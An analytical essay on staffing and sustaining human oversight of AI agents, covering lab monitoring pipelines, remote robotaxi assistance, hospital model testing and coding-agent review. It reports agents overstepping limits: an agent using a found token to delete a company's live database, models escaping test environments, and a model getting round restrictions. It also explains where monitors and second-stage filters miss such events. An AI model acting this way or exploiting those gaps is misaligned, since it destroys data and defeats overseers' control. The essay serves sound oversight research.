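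Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. The technology team then tried to fix the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and orders carrying the flag began activating Power Peg on those servers too.

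Undoing the latest change was disastrous here because the people making the repair did not know, or did not remember, what the flag used to do. It is a sensible first step for someone who knows only that new code has just gone live. Having builders on hand did not ensure that Knight kept their design knowledge. The SEC's case was about missing controls, and Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to forgetting and how much to carelessness. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

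The countermeasures would have taken little effort. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have found the missed server, that a new test in 2005 could have found the broken counter, and that staff could have prevented the losses if they had monitored the emails. These conclusions are hindsight about one case, but each check addresses a specific step that went wrong.

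Knight's records were poor as well. Its staff spent nearly a year adding missing trading desks and systems to the written description of its controls, and reviewers had to correct the description before they could evaluate anything. In an earlier accident, in October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

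The software firm could list every instruction, setting and tool in the claims agent, record an owner and last test date for each, and delete whatever has no owner. Twice a year, it could also run a drill in which the team has to disconnect a copy of the agent before looking for the cause of a fault. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technical staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading.

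### When the system changes

A model update can make a handler's knowledge wrong even if she has forgotten nothing. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still make the person and the AI perform worse together, because the new version makes mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one.

Suppose the agent's old version gets 20 of 300 claims wrong, and all 20 involve two separate leaks. The handler knows this weakness and catches 16 of them, so four wrong payments go out. The new version gets ten claims wrong, but these are scattered among claims for windscreens and stolen bicycles. She catches two of them, so eight wrong payments go out. The software firm can truthfully say it has halved the error rate, even though the insurer now makes twice as many wrong payments.

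*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues more broadly that each jump in an AI system's ability raises the standard its supervisor has to meet and takes away some of the practice that would help the supervisor meet it. It leaves out that a better system also makes fewer mistakes for a supervisor to miss, though the remaining mistakes may be harder to recognise, as they are for this handler. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), which revisits Bainbridge's warnings 40 years later, adds that people struggle to understand AI and adapt to it.

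Labs retire old models on dates they choose, so the insurer can't keep the old version forever. When the lab retires it, the handlers lose the use of much of what they have learned. The engineers can also no longer run a doubtful claim through the old version to find out whether a fault is new.

Knowledge can also go out of date even if nobody changes the agent. If building costs rise by 15% after a bad storm, an agent that uses last year's price list will underpay for ceiling repairs. The handlers' sense of a normal repair bill will be out of date as well, so they may not notice until customers complain. If thousands of customers install solar panels, the agent will receive kinds of claims that neither its builders nor its supervisors have seen.

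Nobody seems to have tested whether having handlers requalify after each update, as pilots do, would prevent this. Stringham and colleagues' lessons on a model's weak spots offer indirect support, but handlers would need a new lesson for each version. The software firm could shorten each lesson by running both versions on the same past claims and showing handlers only those that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

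Bansal and colleagues also proposed that builders address this by penalising new errors more heavily when training the next version. This can make the new version somewhat less accurate, so a software firm that competes on accuracy may not want to do it, even if the insurer would end up with fewer wrong payments.

### Builders who did not write the code

Naur could assume that the programmers who understood a program had written it. AI systems now write a growing share of code. In 2023, when researchers released SWE-bench, a test made from real problems in open-source software, the best system solved under 5% of them. By mid-2026, according to the World Economic Forum article, leading systems solved well over 90% of a human-checked version. An engineer at the software firm therefore has little reason to write the agent's policy lookup tool by hand.

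There is little direct evidence on how well engineers understand code that AI wrote for them. Shen and Tamkin studied people learning a library someone else had written, with an AI assistant that only answered questions. They expect people to learn even less from agents that write code with little prompting, because having to phrase a question makes people think about the task. This prediction is reasonable but untested in their study. An engineer who maintains a program for years has far more time to learn from its failures than the participants had in a 35-minute exercise.

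Repairs are a particular worry because they are the main reason to keep builders available. Four people in the experiment repeatedly asked the assistant to find their errors or check their code. They took 31 minutes on average, longer than any other group with AI, and had the lowest quiz score, 24%. An engineer who works this way may get the claims agent running again without learning what was wrong with it, so she could tell the handlers little about which other claims the fault affected.

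AI could also preserve some design knowledge. With an assistant that can read all of a company's code, Knight's programmers could have found out what the flag would switch on before they reused it. When an engineer works with an AI agent, their exchanges often record which designs they rejected and why. Engineers working alone rarely write this down, so the software firm should keep those exchanges with the code. Somebody still has to ask the right question and recognise a wrong answer, so for each part of the agent the firm needs at least a couple of people who understand it without help.

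The firm could ask engineers to explain each change to a colleague, without AI, before it goes live. It could also have them repair a planted fault in a copy of the agent once a month, with their AI tools switched off. The two people who scored 86% in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did something like the first exercise when they questioned the assistant about its code, but two people are too few to prove that it works. Both exercises slow work, and a firm whose competitors skip them will be tempted to skip them too.

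### Early signs

Knowledge usually slips before anything expensive happens, and the insurer can look for signs of it:

| What is slipping | An early sign | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at settling claims | Handlers disagree more often about claims they settle without the agent | Give them more claims to settle by hand, with feedback |
| Track of what the agent is doing | With her screen off, a handler can't say which kinds of claim the agent is holding back today | Shorten her reviewing shifts and give her part of the task |
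| Newcomers' skill | New staff catch the faults described in the handover pack but miss variations on them | Send them back to settling claims by hand |
| Records | An automatic message keeps arriving that nobody can explain | Find the owner of whatever sends it before the next update |
| Knowledge of the current version | Handlers keep checking for a mistake that the agent no longer makes | Show them the claims that only the new version gets wrong |
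| Builders' understanding | The first repair often fails, or the engineer can't explain it without asking an AI | Have a second engineer trace the fault by hand |

The screen-off test resembles one that Endsley developed for pilots, in which researchers freeze a simulator, blank the displays and ask the pilots what is going on. A team leader at the insurer could run the screen-off test in two minutes.

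A single sign may mean little. Handlers may disagree more in a month with many strange claims, and any engineer can get a first repair wrong. If two or three signs appear together, the insurer should plant another set of faults straight away and lower the agent's payment limit until the results come back.

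## How AI developers staff monitoring of the systems they still run

The lab that trained the model still runs it on its own computers and processes every request from the agent, but it has handed over control of how the model is used. If the insurer's handlers slowly lose their skill at settling claims, the lab will probably not find out.

### What a lab can see

One request from the claims agent might contain the software firm's instructions, a customer's letter and a plumber's estimate. The lab can use automatic screening to check the letter for hidden instructions, or to notice that someone has started using the insurer's account to write malware. The lab can't follow the claim any further, and it often can't tell the purpose of a request, since a debt collector and a fraudster may both want a stern letter about an unpaid bill.

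How well a lab can monitor its systems depends heavily on whether it keeps the text of requests. Some business customers have a zero-retention agreement, under which the lab deletes each request after answering it. The lab can still screen requests as they arrive, but its staff can't reread them later or compare them with earlier ones. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, Anthropic intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a hacking campaign may consist of many requests that each look harmless. The company has also seen attackers use a stolen account or key against the customer it belonged to, and it caught several of them only by examining many requests together. Keeping data can therefore protect customers, but an insurer that handles many bank details may still prefer deletion.

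Many companies use a lab's model through another firm's cloud. Amazon designed its Bedrock service so that the companies whose models it offers could not see customers' prompts, which left Amazon to look for abuse. Anthropic says it has no view of how its models are used when they run on the Pentagon's own systems.

A lab loses the most control over a model when it lets anyone download the weights, the numbers that training produces. When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it warned that it could not add safeguards or revoke access afterwards.

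| How the customer gets the model | What the lab's staff can see | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| From the lab, which keeps records | Requests and answers, grouped by account, until the lab deletes them | The lab or the customer |
| From the lab, with zero retention | Whatever automatic screening catches as a request arrives | The lab or the customer |
| Through another firm's cloud | Whatever the cloud firm passes on | The cloud firm or the customer |
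| On a classified network | Nothing, unless the customer reports it | The customer |
| As downloaded weights | Nothing, unless somebody reports it | Whoever runs the copy |

### Who watches the customers

At Anthropic, a team called Safeguards does most of this monitoring. In August 2025, the company said the team included policy and enforcement specialists, data scientists, engineers and threat investigators. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, screen requests and can block an answer. Staff decide what the classifiers should look for and investigate suspicious patterns. They can warn a customer or, in severe cases, close the account.

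The investigators also publish some of their findings. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes abuse from December 2025 to August 2026. In it, the investigators give code names to the groups responsible and try to estimate how much harm those groups did with AI that they could not have done without it.

OpenAI has investigators, and its job advertisements for them have mentioned an on-call rota for urgent cases outside normal working hours. In August 2025, the company said that when its systems detect a ChatGPT user who seems to be planning to hurt someone, a small team trained in its usage policies reads the conversation and may ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police.

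A developer can badly misjudge whether a user is dangerous. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user in British Columbia over messages about violence. The company considered contacting the police but decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat. The user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, and OpenAI later changed its criteria for contacting the police. The case is easier to judge in hindsight, but it shows how little a lab can do with what it notices. Staff could close the account, but then they could no longer see what the user was planning.

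Google divides the work among several groups. Its Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers across all of Google's products, reports on misuse of the Gemini models and disables the accounts involved. Under its 2025 terms for paying developers, Google kept prompts and answers for 55 days to look for abuse, and authorised employees could read what the automatic screening had flagged. Google DeepMind, which develops the models, has safety councils that review risk assessments and plans but don't monitor daily traffic.

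All these teams look mainly for customers who mean harm. An agent that pays for old leaks breaks no usage policy, so they have no reason to investigate it. Anthropic's staff also hear about strange behaviour outside the company through emails, social media posts and the thumbs-down button in its app, according to its April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The insurer's handlers might therefore get a quicker answer through the software firm, if that firm has a contact at the lab.

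AI labs have published more about who may approve a model than about who may switch one off. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the main decisions together, and the company promised to prepare for emergencies in which it would have to restrict access to a model. These provisions don't specify which employee could withdraw a faulty model overnight or on a weekend. OpenAI took days to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o, though it may have spent more of that time deciding that the fault was serious than withdrawing the model.

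### Watching the agents that staff use

Labs also use their own agents to write code and run experiments. The same company is then builder, deployer and operator, and it can usually see both the request to the agent and the result, so if builders have an advantage as supervisors, it should be visible in this case.

Anthropic described its monitoring in unusual detail in its April update. Claude models review much of what agents do for most of the company's staff, checking all of some kinds of use and samples of others. They review actions after the agents have taken them, so a person can investigate and reverse an action but not prevent it. In tests on ordinary internal traffic, these monitors flagged around 1% of what they read. A second stage discards most of the flags and summarises the rest. Researchers who specialise in controlling AI then read about 50 records of agents' work a week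 and pass on anything serious.

Reviewing those 50 records would take little more than one full-time job, even at an hour each. So the people depend heavily on what the software selects. Anthropic tested the second stage much as the insurer tested its handlers, by planting five records of bad behaviour in a day's traffic. Four reached the researchers, but five records are too few to establish a rate. Outside the test, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs on two occasions. The monitors flagged both, but the second stage passed neither on to a person. Anthropic says this was probably because it had set up that stage to look for more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

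*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another case, in which an employee's agent was working entirely outside the monitoring when one of its helper agents deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that would confirm this.

When somebody at Anthropic notices strange AI behaviour, they report it on the company's internal chat system, and staff decide how much effort it deserves. They are more likely to set up a well-staffed team for a major problem than for a rare one with no clear route to serious harm. The company has not tested how good these investigations are, but it let a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in its automatic monitoring.

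In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests in another company's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that immediately blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also extended its monitoring of agents' past activity to most other internal use. It admits that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

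The same account includes one of the few staffing figures any lab has published. From April, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning, and most had done so by early summer. This shows that a lab can find people quickly once its leaders are alarmed, but not how many stay on the work afterwards. An insurer whose agent misbehaves when the lab isn't alarmed can't expect a response on that scale.

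Backlogs also occur when builders do the reviewing, as happened at Anthropic. The company trains its models partly on practice tasks, and people had to decide what to do when software flagged a task as faulty. By spring 2026, the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. Some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. Anthropic froze changes for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, and later tightened the rules for dismissing a flag. These reviewers were checking training material rather than a live system, but like a claims handler with 200 approvals to get through, they had more to review than they could keep up with.

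Human reviewers can also lose all sight of possible misuse if the software stops recording flags. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting turned off both Anthropic's biological weapons filters and the record of flags for outside contractors who rated the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a Claude model later searched the stored text and flagged 1,197 conversations. Excluding those from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the model left 62. Staff read those and 30 others chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Having people read only 92 conversations from 11 months of traffic may be the only practical way to review it, but the result is only as reliable as the automatic search.

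OpenAI also brings people in late. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automatic layers that monitor the company's internal traffic before people respond. The first uses probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. A second model then reviews the case, an AI agent investigates it, and a further automatic investigation follows. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's approach to models in external use as protection "at scale", which probably means even fewer human readers per request.

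Google DeepMind's safety framework proposes automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning if the model becomes able to undermine human control. It does not specify who would read the alerts.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. They work on site, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and what they may publish. This is closer to an independent check than a risk officer employed by the company can provide. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

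### What the labs have to disclose

None of the three labs seems to publish how many people monitor its models, what share of flagged requests a person reads, or how long a customer's report waits for an answer. Anthropic's figure of 50 records a week is an exception, but it covers only the company's own staff. Percentages can also be hard to interpret without the totals. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model had got round its restrictions to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the internal outputs the company monitored. If there were 100 million such outputs, that could still be close to 10,000 cases.

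AI developers have reason to keep some details of their monitoring private, because an abuser who knew exactly what the staff read, and when, could exploit that knowledge. This reason applies much less to headcount or average response time, which an insurer would want to know before relying on a developer.

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that makers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it. Its safety chapter, which covers only the most capable models, requires signatories to keep monitoring a model after release, state who is responsible for managing its risks, and give those people enough staff, money and information. The code sets no minimum for any of these. Signatories send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. Officials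 might therefore learn how many people monitor a model, but a company that uses it, such as an insurer, would not.

The code is more specific about serious incidents. A company must make a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property, basic rights or the environment.

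California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and how they manage the risk of catastrophe from models their own staff use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of that risk. They must report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

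These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a lab with few people monitoring its systems may have fewer incidents to report. The state laws also define incidents in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so neither would normally require a lab to tell anyone about an update that caused AI agents to overpay claims at 500 insurers.

### Robotaxis and the people who answer them

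Robotaxi companies also run the systems they built, and they have had to disclose more about their staff. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how they use remote workers. His office published the replies, including those of Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 for every hour an agent is on duty. The company declined to give Markey its own ratio of agents to vehicles or the number of requests its agents handle, because it regards both as trade secrets.

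Waymo's agents work at four sites, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half are in the United States and half in the Philippines, where outside vendors supply the staff under Waymo's supervision. Presumably few if any of the agents designed the software.

Agents work from a shared pool and are not assigned to particular cars. When the driving software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and an available agent with the right certificate answers within seconds. The agent may only need to check whether someone is still in the car, or may need to suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion, and it resolves most of its requests itself before an agent answers.

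A more senior group, the Event Response Team, works only in the United States. It deals with collisions, talks to police and riders, and arranges towing. Its members could also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February they had done this only in training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They may drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

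Waymo trains these agents to have a functional knowledge of its software. They attend lectures on what the software can do, practise on recordings of real events, and pass a separate test for each type of request before handling that type live. They requalify every six months, and an agent who makes a mistake loses their certification until they retrain. The insurer could also test handlers separately on each type of claim, so that a new handler could review windscreen claims before she is ready for water damage.

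The agents normally see only what the software refers to them, a weakness that training can't remove. If the software misjudges a scene without registering any uncertainty, it sends no request, and someone else has to notice the mistake, such as a passenger or an engineer who reads the records later.

Remote help can also introduce mistakes. Markey's staff cite federal investigators who found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. Every company had assured the senator that its software would reject dangerous advice. One incident doesn't show how often the advice is wrong, and all seven companies refused to say how often their agents give it. Markey, a critic of the industry, also treats the Filipino agents' lack of American driving licences as a serious risk without showing that they make more mistakes than their colleagues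 in Arizona.

A shared pool of agents works best when requests arrive independently. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some sent the agents a confirmation request first. So many requests arrived at once that the agents fell behind, and waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

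Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are, and if they have too much to do, it can bring in more people or take robotaxis out of service. An AI lab could similarly slow the release of a new model when reports pile up, though its customers would be less patient than people waiting for a taxi. The insurer will face its heaviest load after a storm, when thousands of ceilings leak at once and the agent refers more claims than usual to the same six handlers.

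## How deployers staff supervision

No rule required the insurer to assign six handlers to its agent. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, but it lets deployers decide how many, and few companies publish their numbers. Most of the evidence on who supervises purchased AI comes from hospitals and from programmers who use coding agents.

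### Who checks the models in American hospitals

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals in a national survey used predictive AI linked to their patient records system. These models estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to get worse overnight or miss an appointment. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 80% had models from the company that sold them the records system, and half had built some of their own.

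A hospital can test a bought model by running it on its own patients and comparing the predictions with what happened. In a 2025 paper on the 2023 edition of the survey, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to test. So were hospitals that had developed their own models, as MedTech Dive reported. The hospitals that depended most on a vendor were therefore the least likely to know whether its model worked on their patients.

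*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2024 figures, which come from an American Hospital Association survey. Chang and colleagues work for the federal office that funds the survey. The association invites the chief executive of every US hospital to take part, and the person who knows most about the hospital's IT usually answers. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 71% tested all or most of their models for accuracy that year, up from 63% in 2023, and 57% tested all or most for bias, up from 44%. In 2024, 58% monitored all or most of their models after putting them into use, and another fifth monitored a few.

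Between 15% and 21% of respondents answered "don't know" to each of these questions. If the chief information officer doesn't know whether anyone monitors the hospital's models, a nurse who distrusts a risk score may have trouble finding out whom to tell.

The 2024 survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating the models:

| Who is accountable | Share of hospitals with predictive AI |
|---|---|
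| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Heads of divisions or departments | 60% |
| A committee for clinical decision support | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| More than one of these | 74% |

Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where operating staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same models. The comparison gives hospitals more credit than the evidence supports, because they reported who is accountable, but not how many hours anyone spends on the work or whether those people can switch a model off. A committee that meets once a month can approve a model, but it won't notice if the scores stop making sense between meetings.

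### What one hospital found when it looked

In the best-known local test, from 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined a model meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days. Epic, the largest American supplier of patient records systems, had sold the model to hundreds of hospitals.

Wong and colleagues ran the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. At the alert level the team chose, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so about seven of every eight alerts were false. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or two-thirds of the total. Of the patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

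Epic had reported much better results. One common measure is how often a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, while Michigan's was 0.63. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The company later revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data first, which suggests that it accepts that local work matters.

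The Michigan team could do this without Epic's code, because it had the patients' records and knew who had fallen ill. A small hospital has such records too, but may have nobody with the time to analyse them.

Local testing may also be getting harder. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, more hospitals now use AI that writes text than AI that predicts. Hospitals can eventually check a sepsis score against what happened to the patient, but a summary of a consultation can leave out an allergy and still look fine, so somebody who knows the patient has to read it.

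### Eight tutors and a study assistant

Very few researchers have watched people supervise an AI system for longer than an afternoon. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) follows eight tutors on a university statistics course in Germany for three months. Besides teaching weekly classes and marking exercises, each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week between students and an AI study assistant, and comment on how the assistant had behaved.

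The 159 students had 2,493 exchanges with the assistant over the term. At five conversations a week each, the tutors would have read about a fifth of them.

The tutors agreed that this light load was manageable, but they called the work boring and tedious and brought it up less and less in their weekly meetings as the term went on. One said that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. They also couldn't tell whether their comments changed the assistant. For most of the term the comments had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to judge their quality first.

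The tutors also didn't know what they were aiming for. One noticed that he had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no screen design can fix this, because somebody in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. The insurer has the same problem if nobody has told its handlers how generous the agent should be with small water claims. Two handlers could both follow their instructions and still reach opposite verdicts on the same payment.

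In the ninth week, the researchers added several features to the tutors' screen and rewrote the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' comments. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read and a page where they could share odd ones with each other. Afterwards, seven of the eight rated their own mastery of the task higher. The tutors also asked for more frequent feedback on their comments and more frequent changes to the assistant.

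The filter has a drawback for supervision. People who choose the most interesting conversations will rarely look at the dull ones, so they may miss mundane faults such as a slightly wrong total. An employer could let reviewers choose half of their cases and draw the rest at random.

The study had just eight tutors, their assistant only chatted, and the researchers did not measure how many of its mistakes the tutors missed. But if five conversations a week can feel like a chore, a company should expect trouble keeping people attentive to 60 alerts a day.

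### How programmers supervise their agents

Programmers who use a coding agent are usually operators of a system that their employer bought. They are unusually well equipped to supervise it because they can read and run the code it writes.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews conducted in July and August 2025 with 17 people who supervised AI agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewees rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their supervision beforehand, by restricting what the agent could access, agreeing on a plan with it and splitting the job into small pieces, or afterwards, by reviewing the result.

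Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code and had to recheck everything after each correction they requested. So they took shortcuts by skimming, assuming that the agent had followed its plan, and accepting code that passed its tests. Those who knew least about a subject trusted the agent most. One developer, who had shipped a feature in Go without having known the language a month before, said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

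Not everyone worked this way. One programmer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on him knowing what the code did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that nobody else would use. Both approaches seem sensible, since a mistake would do more harm in the first case. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to too much work. They may be, but we can't tell from the interviews how many faults got through. The programmers also mostly gave their agents small jobs, and agents have since taken on much longer ones.

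Anthropic's study of Claude Code covered far more people, and the company interpreted the results as a sign that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work. But Claude Code's default settings at the time required people to approve every action, so some users may only have been changing a setting they disliked. The Decoder also cites more ambitious tasks and a better product as possible reasons for the shift.

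Those results don't show whether people catch dangerous actions, which Anthropic tested directly for *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

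Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that reads each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, and people blocked six that it had allowed. Requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want this result. The testers also weren't protecting their own work, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose company's database is at stake. But real users approve 97% of such requests, while they reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts a job. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. The insurer could therefore ask a handler to approve the agent's approach to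 a whole claim and leave the small steps to software.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for most individual and team customers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Firms that let agents make changes alone

Some companies have already dropped human review for part of their work. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 140 readers and panel members of VentureBeat, a technology news site. Just over half of the respondents had the final say on buying AI. Among those whose companies used autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk agents change live systems based on automatic tests alone. Another 24% were building towards this, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

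In July, only 20% had expected to keep it. That is a large change for one month, but VentureBeat surveyed a different group of volunteers each time. The August group contained more senior buyers, though the shift also appeared among senior buyers alone. The results are too unreliable to establish a trend across business as a whole.

The companies had reason for caution. Of the respondents whose firms test their AI before launch, 61% recalled at least one agent or feature in the previous year that passed its tests and then failed in front of customers. Human review was the most common answer, by a small margin, when respondents were asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, with 30% choosing it. These figures don't show how many reviewers a company employs or how long they spend on each change.

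### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it, using one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

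The agent had been doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, it searched the company's code and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the job. The token gave broad permissions, including permission to delete live data.

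The disruption lasted 30 hours, and Crane and Railway both said afterwards that the data had been recovered, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway had separate disaster backups and also fixed the weak point in its system.

Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". When he asked the agent to explain, it listed the safety rules it had broken. People quoted this "confession" widely, but an agent's own explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong.

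A person watching the agent could hardly have saved the database. She would have had to be looking at the right moment, realize that the command would affect more than the test copy, and stop it within nine seconds. A request for approval would have given her more time, but Anthropic's testers mostly approved dangerous commands even when the session paused until they answered.

Three companies could have prevented the loss earlier, without anyone watching the agent. PocketOS could have kept the powerful token out of the agent's reach, or kept a backup with another company. Railway could have delayed deletions by a day, issued tokens with narrower permissions, or stored customers' backups where the same command couldn't reach them. Cursor could have blocked destructive commands by default. Anthropic, which trained the model, had no way of knowing which database mattered to a car rental firm.

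Of the companies involved, PocketOS had the most to lose and was the only one that could see the whole arrangement. But a small company may not know that a token it made for one purpose can also delete everything, whereas Railway knew what its tokens could do. Crane is right that the vendors left a hidden danger, but he had the authority to give the agent less access. The programmers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did this sort of preparation before starting a job.

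Written instructions were not enough. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* argues that limits have to be enforced by the system's architecture because a prompt is only a request. For the insurer, that would mean a hard cap on daily payments.

### How many people the alerts need

Limits like that can't catch everything, so larger deployers also have software pick out suspicious cases for people to read. Suppose an online retailer uses agents to answer customers and issue refunds. The agents complete 200,000 runs (jobs from start to finish) a day. Software flags 0.5% of the runs, and a reviewer needs six minutes for each flagged run.

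That makes 1,000 alerts and 100 hours of review a day. A reviewer has perhaps six productive hours a day after breaks, meetings and training, so the retailer needs about 17 people on duty. It needs 24 to cover seven days a week with people who work five. Holidays and sickness would bring that to roughly 28.

Suppose one run in 10,000, or 20 a day, does real harm, such as sending a refund to a thief. If the software flags 90% of them, 18 of the 1,000 alerts are real, 982 are false, and two harmful runs never reach a person. Each reviewer reads about 60 alerts a day and sees roughly one real case, at no predictable time.

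The table shows what happens if the retailer changes the alert rate or the time per alert, assuming that a stricter filter, which flags only 0.1% of runs, would catch half of the harmful runs and a looser filter would catch 95%.

| Share of runs flagged | Minutes per alert | Hours of review a day | Reviewers for seven-day cover | Real cases among the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 20 | 5 | 10 of 200 |
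| 0.5% | 2 | 33 | 8 | 18 of 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 6 | 100 | 24 | 18 of 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 15 | 250 | 59 | 18 of 1,000 |
| 2% | 6 | 400 | 94 | 19 of 4,000 |

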